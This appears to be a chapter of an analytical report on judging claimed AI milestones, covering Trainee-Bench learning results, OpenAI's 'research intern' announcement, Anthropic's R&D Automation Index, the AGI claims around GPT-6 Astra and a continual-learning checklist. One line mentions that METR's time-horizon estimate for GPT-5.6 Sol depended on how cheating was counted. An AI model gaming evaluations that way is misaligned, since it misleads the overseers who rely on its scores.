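Trainee-Bench, a smaller benchmark published in January 2026, did test whether agents improve when the same kind of work comes back. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which places an agent in a simulated company as a new intern. A program fills 181 task templates with random names, files and figures so the agent can't memorise the answers. The agent has several tasks at once and must interrupt its work for meetings.

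The agent, working as an intern, also has to find out how the company works. For example, a marketing manager, played by a language model, knows where the advertising handbook is but mentions it only if the intern asks about advertising strategy. Agents get partial credit for each checkpoint they reach, such as asking the right person or getting a manager's authorisation. GLM-5 completed the most tasks, at 45%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 35%, while GPT-5.1 completed 23%.

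To test learning, Fu and colleagues gave agents two working days with the same types of task in the same order but different details. After the first day, the agent received feedback on every checkpoint it had missed, for example that it should have asked the personnel department who maintains the website. It then wrote down lessons for the second day. The scores are average shares of checkpoints:

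| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Both models did worse overall on the second day. Fu and colleagues explain that the lessons covered only the checkpoints an agent had missed, but on the second day it often failed at different ones. On easy tasks, it had made few mistakes and so had few lessons, and those could mislead it.

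This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. It did not test a fresh copy of the agent on the second day's tasks, which may have been harder. DeepSeek-R1's overall score for the second day is also higher than its scores on both easy and hard tasks, which is possible only if the averages weight the tasks differently. Both models were already old when the benchmark appeared, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that firms can buy now.

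Fu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's performance on two tasks with and without human help. In one hard task, the intern had to choose advertising channels in a city within a budget, using maps of where the target customers were. GPT-4o scored 0.31 without help, 0.62 when given the correct population figures, and 1.00 when given both the figures and the right method. In the other task, planning a team event, telling it the valid dates and supplying the files raised its score from 0.17 to 0.72, but further hints did not help because it still made calculation errors. Fu and colleagues report that guidance raised the average for the two tasks from 0.24 to 0.83, though their detailed figures give 0.86. Learning from its own experience had raised its score on hard tasks by only 0.04.

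The comparison favours guidance because the hints addressed the task at hand, while the agent's lessons came from a different version of it. The hints also left the intern with less work to do. But the experiment shows that GPT-4o could often do the work once it had the right information, and that finding this information was a large part of the difficulty. Tests that put everything into the brief, as GDPval does, don't measure whether an agent can find the information itself.

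The advertising task also shows a weakness of partial credit. When GPT-4o received only the hint about the method, it scored 0.85, even though it used the wrong population figures and so produced a wrong plan. That plan would have failed under the exam's strict checklists.

The sample criterion for accounts-payable work gives the agent ten hours of a manager's time but barely limits what the manager may say. One hint about the method raised GPT-4o's score from 0.31 to 0.85, so ten hours of such hints could let an agent pass even if it learns very little by itself. The tester should record everything the manager says and give the fresh copy of the agent the same general instructions about method.

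## Judging whether a milestone has been reached

A record of the manager's hints also helps anyone who later has to judge the result, because a high score means less if people did half the work. Companies rarely publish such records when they announce a milestone. A reader can still learn a lot by asking six questions in this order:

1. *Which exact system did the testers use?* The answer should cover the model version, the harness, any stored notes and all human help. On ARC-AGI-3, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.
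2. *Who chose the tasks?* People who hand an agent only the work they expect it to finish will find it reliable.
3. *Who scored the work, and by what rule?* METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.
4. *Did anyone set a pass mark beforehand?* Otherwise, the company can pick one that its result happens to clear.
5. *How often did the testers repeat the result?* A single run may just have been lucky.
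6. *What did it cost?* The bill should include the time people spent helping.

If nobody can say which system a claim is about, the other five questions can't be answered. A claim that fails a later check may still be true, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it is.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took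 the measurements and published the result.

The announcement's figures describe the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers used from January to August. The tools kept changing during that time, and the announcement does not tie its claim to one system. The researchers chose which tasks to delegate. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty between January and July. The most likely reason is that the agents improved, but researchers may also have become better at choosing and describing tasks for them.

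Over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70% of all tasks of that length, for example, they completed fewer than 35% without help.

This does not contradict OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows human direction and real interns need help too. But the definition doesn't limit how much help agents can get or set a minimum success rate. The intervention figure covers only tasks of up to one working day, while the goal includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so the longer tasks probably required more. However, a six-month average may understate what the newest agents could do by September.

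By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. eWeek says this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It includes the time agents spend on runs that fail.

There are other signs that the agents are useful. Researchers ask fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with faulty experiments. OpenAI probably has agents that fit its definition, but the definition is easy to satisfy. An agent that finished a few three-day tasks with frequent help would arguably qualify.

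In a stricter test, outsiders could draw 100 tasks, each two or three days long, from the researchers' lists. One frozen version of the agent would have to complete 70 of them, with at most an hour of a researcher's time on each. Even this would not test learning, because an agent could pass while needing the same correction every day. A human intern who needed the same correction in August as in June would be unlikely to get a job offer.

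### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which sorts work into levels of automation. The 26% is work at level AL4, where Claude leads under human supervision, so it is not the share of research that Claude does alone.

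Any percentage of this kind depends on the unit counted. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 projects, and each of those takes 10 hours while each of the other 74 takes 100. Claude then leads 26% of the projects but only about 3% of the hours.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models as raters. A model that reads a project's records may credit Claude with a decision that two researchers made in an unrecorded conversation. It may also make the same mistakes as Claude about which results are good. If Anthropic switched to a newer rater between February and August, the switch could account for some of the increase. Anthropic could check for these problems by having the same model rate both months and having people rate a sample without seeing the model's ratings.

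Human ratings can also be inaccurate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an earlier Anthropic report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The 26% figure for the share of work that Claude leads similarly leaves out speedups on projects led by a researcher, even if Claude halves the time each project takes.

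Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That seems right, but it makes outside access more important. The 26% figure would be much more convincing if an independent evaluator could choose which projects to rate.

### Whether Astra is AGI

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Days earlier, Sam Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

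Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. His post gave the number of Nvidia chips used in training, and Fortune (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Brockman shared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Brockman's claim fails the first check because it doesn't specify which of the three systems it is about.

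Huang did not define AGI in September. In March he had said "I think we've achieved AGI" in answer to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined it as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, adds that Huang stressed the company would not have to last. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He was presumably using two definitions, since he presented AGI as having arrived in both March and September.

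In an interview before Astra's release, Brockman had described a milestone that is easier to check. He said that AGI would be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, and that he was "70 to 80% there" (R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 72.6% with partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. Both scores are higher than the previous OpenAI model's, but they are hard to reconcile with "almost any" task. Without human scores on the same tests, it is unclear how far Astra falls short. OpenAI also reports the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, which makes every model in the comparison look better.

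ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, even though Astra's most striking result came from its games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have deterministic rules and closed goals, so they test only a small part of that ability. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

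ARC Prize's figures also show why repeated runs matter. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but 17.5% with low effort. This drop is surprising, and repeating the test would show whether it was due to chance.

Marcus (2026) replied on the day of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He accepted that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He proposed trying it on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, by 6 September he thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria. The article notes that the list is a proposal rather than an accepted standard.

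Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* later took the opposite side, accusing critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop the ten-domain definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but he used the tasks in the bet instead, and Forrester thinks several of those are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The accusation is only partly fair, because both standards predate Astra. But Marcus chose between them after seeing what Astra could do, which gave him some of the same freedom as a company that picks its own pass mark. Grading Astra on the ten-domain profile, with and without notes, would be a better response than either side has given.

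Even that would not persuade everyone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, which benchmark results cannot establish.

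Anyone who accepts Agüera y Arcas's definition can agree that AGI has arrived, but should date its arrival years before Astra. The claim remains unproven under the more demanding definitions. Astra's game results do not show whether it could learn a job.

### Letting a panel decide

A contract can settle such a dispute for the parties by naming a judge in advance. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed such a declaration.

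The panel may no longer have this job. In March 2026, Jacobs still described terms at the two companies as depending on whether someone had achieved AGI, but the URL of Simon Willison's April post suggests that the clause has since lapsed. Anyone relying on it would need to check the current agreement.

The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI judge its own claim to AGI, which would have let the company end its own payments. But OpenAI still decided when to ask for a ruling. Brockman's statement of personal belief would hardly count as a formal declaration, so OpenAI could get publicity for AGI without submitting any evidence.

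Naming experts in a contract does not tell them what to look for, either. Agüera y Arcas and Bach, both experts, would probably vote differently on the same system. A better contract would include the test, the pass mark and the rule on human help. Each company could name one panelist, and those two could choose a third. The panel would then receive a frozen copy of the system, run the test itself and publish its reasons. It would still have to judge whether the testers followed the rules, but it would not have to define AGI.

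### The seven conditions applied to current systems

The sample criterion for accounts-payable work includes a test and pass marks, but nobody has run the test, so all seven conditions, taken exactly as worded, are "not tested". The table instead uses the closest published results on the general ability behind each condition. Learning through notes or other stored context counts in the middle column, but only learning through changes to the weights counts in the last.

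| Condition | If notes count | If only changed weights count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts below the ceiling | Met. Claude Code averaged 0.21 out of 1 on the database task without experience. | Met. The model that edited its own weights started at 57.2% on unseen maths problems. |
| 2. Reaches a set level within a set amount of experience | Not tested on a job. Astra learned games in fewer actions than people. | Not met. Composer learns from billions of tokens of pooled feedback, far more than one manager can give. |
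| 3. Keeps the improvement after a break | Not tested over weeks. Meta claims that Muse Wonder remembers for months, but a claim about memory is not a test of work. | Met, but only in the laboratory. A seven-billion-weight model kept earlier skills while it learned new ones. |
| 4. Applies it to a new kind of work | Not met. In AgentCL, memory often helped little on new tasks and sometimes did harm. | Not tested. A trained model answered indirect questions about new facts, which is not a new kind of work. |
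| 5. Drops what has become false | Not tested separately. The database changed halfway, but Claude Code's average mixes both halves. | Not tested. The facts in the main experiments stayed true after training. |
| 6. Loses no earlier ability | Not tested on general work. A notepad cut Sonnet 4.6's poker winnings by almost two thirds. | Not met. Lin and colleagues' method still cost a small model 11% of its score on general questions. |
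| 7. Stays within the cost limit | Met. Opus 5 spent about $1.91 on each assignment it attempted in the Continual Learning Exam. | Not tested. The training experiments did not price office work. |

The cost figure comes from dividing the $721 cost of Opus 5's second run by the 378 assignments it attempted. Most of these were much larger than an invoice, so an agent with a modest amount of stored history should be able to stay below $2, though it would not if it reread six months of work at every step.

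Both columns of the table give too favorable a picture because they combine results from different systems. The criterion requires one system to meet all seven conditions, and a system can easily meet one condition by failing another, much as Gupta and colleagues' small model forgot little but also learned less.

If notes count, no system has yet shown that it can learn the job, although an existing one might pass the test. The evidence of failure on the fourth condition comes from general memory tests. A firm's expense claims share cost codes and approval limits with its invoices, so lessons may carry over more easily than they did in AgentCL. Agents' notes are also improving. In OpenAI's Codex harness, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier material for anything they left out. This addresses Patel's complaint that summaries lose the reason for a decision.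 OpenAI describes the feature but does not measure how much it improves later work.

If only changed weights count as learning, most agents fail before processing any invoices, because their weights stay frozen while they work. This is true of all 17 agents in the Continual Learning Exam. Trajectory's retraining comes closer, but its customers choose the training data, which the sample criterion does not allow. Under this stricter reading, current products have not met the milestone, and a better result in the six-week trial would not change that unless the agent also updated its own weights.

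Some future agents will probably store what they learn in both their notes and their weights. To find out how much is in each, the tester can delete the notes from a copy of the experienced agent and give it the same 200 invoices again. Suppose a fresh copy gets 120 right and the experienced agent gets 180. If the agent without its notes falls back to 120, everything it learned was in the notes. If it still gets 170, most of the improvement is in the weights. An employer could accept either result, but should ask for this extra run because it shows how much the firm would lose by switching to another model.
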